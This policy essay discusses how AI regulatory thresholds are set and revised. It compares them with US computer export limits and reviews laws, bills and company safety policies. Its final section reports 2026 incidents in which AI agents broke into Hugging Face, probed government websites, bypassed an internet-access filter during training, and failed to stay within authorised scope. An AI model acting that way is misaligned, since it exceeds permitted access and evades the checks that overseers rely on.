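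The three steps have rough counterparts in AI. Training compute resembles enrichment, since it comes early, increases by degrees and usually serves a harmless purpose. A dangerous capability resembles a finished weapon, since it is closer to what people fear but easy to hide. Public release resembles a nuclear test, since everyone can see it, but a developer may have had the dangerous model for months by then. A line based on training compute gives the most warning but also leaves the most room for argument about whether anything is wrong.

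A line is especially easy to work around if it marks an arbitrary point on a scale, is vaguely worded, is hard to verify, or leaves open another route to the same result.

| Weakness | Limit of 10^26 operations | Capability level |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary point on a scale | Yes, since a model just above it is almost the same as one just below | Less so, if the level describes a new kind of ability |
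| Vague wording | Mainly about which computation counts | Yes, for example in how many systems a model must be able to break into |
| Hard to verify | Yes, without inspections | Yes, because the developer usually runs the tests |
| Another route | Distillation, or more computation for each answer | Dangerous abilities for which the developer has no level |

Compute limits and capability levels each have three or four of these weaknesses, but regulators can repair them in different ways. Better inspections and counting rules would help a compute limit a lot, though they wouldn't make 10^26 less arbitrary. A capability level needs a shared definition first, because an inspector can't verify that a model has reached a level that two developers would describe differently.

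### American limits on computer exports

The American limits on computer exports are the nearest precedent for a compute threshold, and they have a much longer record. They were set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which measure a computer's speed, while the FLOP in AI laws measure a total number of operations. The limit applied to exports generally at first, and the figures from 1996 are for countries such as China and Russia.

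| Date of change | Limit above which an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers; 6,500 for military ones from early 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers, up from 20,000 for civilian ones |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
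| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The first increase caused a dispute with Japan. The United States and Japan made most of the world's supercomputers and had coordinated their export controls since 1984. In 1993 the United States decided to raise the limit under their agreement to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its limit only to 1,500. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (1994) then used 1,500 when it revised its definition of a supercomputer.

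In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk and set a separate computer export limit for each. It relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that the spread of computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS was already uncontrollable, and that the same would be true of 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study had no empirical evidence for this conclusion and hadn't assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when the study put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000.

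The new limits cut the number of computer export licences from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was civilian, which even the government sometimes found hard. According to GAO, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine.

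Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that required the president to justify each further increase. He had to report whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had and how those uses would affect national security. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed, and the president could raise that speed only after a six-month wait.

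The president nevertheless raised the limit five more times in the next five years. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) announced a limit of 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers. A year later, the rule in the Federal Register (2000) called 28,000 MTOPS "a realistic and enforceable control level" because computers that fast were widely on sale. The limit for civilian buyers rose more than fifteenfold from July 1999 to January 2002.

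### The auditors' objections

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the limit was failing even before the last two increases. Engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters, and some built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. A research centre in India, one of the countries the limit applied to, also had a cluster made from such parts, though the auditors didn't give its speed. Government experts and the computer industry agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure, because it didn't account for clusters or new processor designs.

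When President Clinton raised the limit to 85,000 in January 2001, he said that he would rather end the controls altogether because no meaningful standard existed, but that the 1997 law required him to keep them. GAO objected in *Export Controls* (2001) that his report still hadn't covered all the military uses of the computers he was releasing.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from an industry group in August 2001. The Bush administration told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would run at about that speed. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making such a server and that some of the others had no plans to. The existing limit also did little to restrict trade, since exporters had applied for only 16 licences above 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 and the government had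 approved 15.

Defense officials told the auditors that the administration had based the 190,000 MTOPS limit on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that speed, which the new limit left uncontrolled, could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. A 2001 government study had judged that a much slower machine, with an effective 10,000 MTOPS, would significantly help Chinese nuclear weapons designers.

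The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but thought its main point was right, because clusters had made control impossible. GAO replied that the Defense Department's own analysis had found clusters less capable than a single fast machine, and that some countries had struggled to build and run them. This reply is slightly at odds with GAO's warning two years earlier that clusters had made the limit ineffective. The two positions are compatible if a limit that can't stop a determined country still forces it to use slower and less reliable equipment. That benefit is smaller than the limit was meant to provide, but it could still have justified keeping the limit.

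The increase also broke with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries, including the United States, that agreed on export controls by consensus. The other members still had a limit of 28,000, and State Department officials feared that acting alone would make later agreements harder. Yet the group adopted 190,000 in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) brought the remaining American rules into line a year later. If one large exporter changes a common limit first and the others have a forum in which to follow, they can still end up with a common limit, though in this case it was much weaker.

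### Replacing the measure

In April 2006 the United States stopped using MTOPS to measure computer performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure rated cheap, widely available processors as equal to the specialised machines that mattered most for national security. It also counted simple operations that had become common in home computers, which could overstate a machine's scientific usefulness by up to a factor of two.

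The new measure counted only high-precision floating-point operations and multiplied the total by a weight of 0.9 for vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, or 0.3 for other designs. The limit was 0.75, so a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while other computers could reach 2.5 trillion. Officials had therefore made the limit three times stricter for the machines they worried about. An AI law could similarly give extra weight to reinforcement learning, but developers would argue about what the weight should be.

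The government had considered simpler and more complicated alternatives, from counting a computer's processors to measuring how fast it moved data, but each either raised problems of definition or required more of the manufacturers' confidential information. In 2016 the government raised the new limit under the measure it chose too, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

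The 2006 rule also shows that regulators can miss copies of a number when they change it, even within a single agency's regulations. One section on licence processing still referred to 500 MTOPS, a figure the Bureau of Industry and Security admits it had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. The AI threshold of 10^26 now appears in the laws of three states and in several federal bills. If one legislature changes it, the old number will stay in force elsewhere unless the others follow or federal law overrides them.

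To keep a compute threshold in step with the largest AI models, regulators would have to raise it faster than export officials raised the limit on computers. That limit rose nearly a thousandfold in the eight years to 2002. If the compute of the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, the threshold would have to rise a thousandfold in a little over four years.

The limit had to rise, because at 195 MTOPS it would have covered every desktop. But that doesn't justify raising it ahead of the market, or without the study of military uses that the law required. Congress had asked for reasons but had not reserved the power to reject bad ones, and the auditors could only criticise each increase after the president had announced it.

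### Who may change today's thresholds

Current laws and bills differ a great deal in who can move the AI threshold and which way.

| Text | Who changes the number | Direction | Test | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | Up or down | Whether the threshold reflects the state of the art | When necessary |
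| California SB 53 | The legislature | Up or down | Left to the legislature | A state agency makes recommendations every year |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official | Up only | Whether the law covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others | Review at least every two years |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress must approve any change | Up or down | Left to Congress | None fixed |

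The Commission has the most freedom, partly because "the state of the art" can support either raising or lowering the threshold. The largest models have grown, which is a reason to raise it. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must also consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. So far the result has been delay. In April 2026, four months before the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules, it hadn't committed to any update, although experts and some EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were about to pass the 2023 figure, and described a conflict between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable.

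Predictability is a good reason for the Commission to wait before changing the threshold. A developer that planned a training run around 10^25 operations would object if the threshold had dropped to 10^24 by the time the run ended. But the Commission's silence also leaves developers uncertain, because they know it could change the threshold and can't tell whether it will.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can make the changes. This makes the threshold hard to change quietly and produces a public record of how well it is working. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see the whole law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. They point out that governments risk entrenching an ineffective rule if they act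 too soon and leaving society exposed if they wait. If legislators read the annual recommendations, these are a suitable way to inform later policies.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The official must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, and the effect on the companies covered, and must publish each decision and the reasons for it. A new number can't take effect for at least 180 days. These duties resemble those Congress imposed on the president in 1997 and have the same gap, because nobody outside the department has to accept the reasons.

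Its main defect is that the official can raise the threshold but not lower it. Suppose the official raises it to 10^27 in 2029, and testers discover the next year that models trained with 3 × 10^26 operations can help design a pathogen. The bill's own test would then require a lower threshold, but only Congress could set one, by passing a new law. A mistaken increase is therefore much harder to undo than a mistaken refusal to increase. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small developers that no official could suddenly bring them under the law. That is a reasonable aim, but the revenue and spending tests already protect most of them from the heavier duties.

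The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires Congress to approve changes to its threshold, which makes this the firmest of the four lines. A developer would have little hope of getting the number changed before its next model. However, Congress rarely acts quickly on technical matters, and drift could make the threshold nearly useless before Congress changed it.

A legislature could apply the argument about midnight and compromise between these two by allowing changes only on a fixed date and only by a whole power of ten. Everyone would know when the line might move and could guess where it would go, and nobody could ask for a small adjustment to suit one planned model. The export limits had no such rule. Figures such as 12,300 and 190,000 were tied to particular products, and few people outside the industry would have remembered them.

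A legislature can also keep the old threshold and add a higher one. For example, models trained with more than 10^26 operations would still need a basic report, while those trained with more than 10^27 would need outside testing. Developers would have to file reports on more and more ordinary models, but a simple report takes little work, and the record might be useful if one of those models turned out to be dangerous.

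### Companies that rewrite their own promises

Gandhi's problem fits company policies better than it fits laws. The company deciding whether to loosen its policy also wants to release the next model, and with each new model it may have more customers and investors to disappoint.

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 (February 2026) dropped that unconditional commitment and instead tied some delays to what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may simply take the lead and set the pace for everyone.

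OpenAI's provision for relaxing its safeguards has a related rationale. Once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's own restrictions prevent less harm. OpenAI must still stay more protective than the rival, but that is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards. The main limit is therefore the condition that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

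Both reasons are valid but incomplete. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer that pauses while its rival goes ahead gets the worst result, and a developer that promises to pause in all circumstances accepts that risk. Critics reply that the promise was supposed to withstand competition, since a company has little need for a public commitment to be careful when caution has no downside.

Another weakness of conditional promises is that somebody has to go first. If five companies will each pause only after seeing strong evidence that the other four are being careful, none will begin a pause, even if all five would prefer one. An unconditional promise from one company could have started the process if the others had believed it. But it is doubtful that they would have followed, since none had committed to do so, and Anthropic would have risked pausing alone.

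A voluntary policy has no real equivalent of Gandhi's friend, who destroys Gandhi's possessions if Gandhi takes too many pills. The FRONTIER Act would provide part of one. The U.S. House text would require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that broke its own framework would also break the law. The developer could still change the framework, though it would have to publish a justification within 30 days after any material change. The 1997 export law at least required the president to give reasons before some of his changes took effect.

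Federal regulations would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would limit how far a company could weaken its commitments, but the bill doesn't require those minimums to include a pause. If the regulator's minimum allowed it, a company could therefore publish its reasons and legally replace a promise to pause with a promise to assess the risk. A waiting period before a weaker policy took effect would give customers, employees and regulators time to object. An exception for emergencies would be easy to write, because a company seldom needs to weaken its safeguards urgently.

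### Lines and incidents in the 2026 pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026, which is evidence that a company will sometimes slow down despite competition. It's less clear how much its published capability levels influenced that decision.

The best argument for the levels is OpenAI's decision in August to pause some internal work on Astra because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. The company had defined Critical in advance, and no one had reported any harm from Astra. The level seems to have given OpenAI a reason to act on a particular day, when it might otherwise have kept debating the test results. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only a few weeks earlier, which may have made its managers more willing to read the rules strictly than they would have been in June.

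The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was partly a response to that break-in. A further pause in September, which covered training of OpenAI's most capable models, was more clearly a response to incidents, though news accounts disagree about which one mattered. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Press Trust of India said the trigger was an agent that had bypassed a filter on its internet access during training on September 20. Neither account describes a model reaching a new capability level.

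GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters account of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI acted on a test result before release, as a capability policy is supposed to make a company do. But High and Critical describe what a model can do, and the problem here was whether it kept to its instructions. OpenAI appears to have made a judgement about one model rather than applied a line that another developer could have read beforehand.

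An incident has some of the qualities of a good focal point. It happens on a definite date, the victim can confirm it, and news reports quickly make it common knowledge. Rivals can also see that the company has a real reason to stop, which is hard to see from internal test scores. But the damage comes first. That may be tolerable for a break-in that engineers can contain, but not for a released pathogen.

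Pauses after an incident are also hard for others to match. When OpenAI stopped training in September, a competitor whose agents had behaved well could reasonably think that the problem was OpenAI's alone, and it had no rule for how serious an incident of its own would have to be before it should stop too. Companies could agree on that in advance. For example, they might promise that if one of their agents gains access to another organisation's computers without permission, they will suspend similar training until an outside evaluator has reviewed the cause. Such a line would be easier to observe than a capability level, because the affected organisation would have a strong reason to report the incident.
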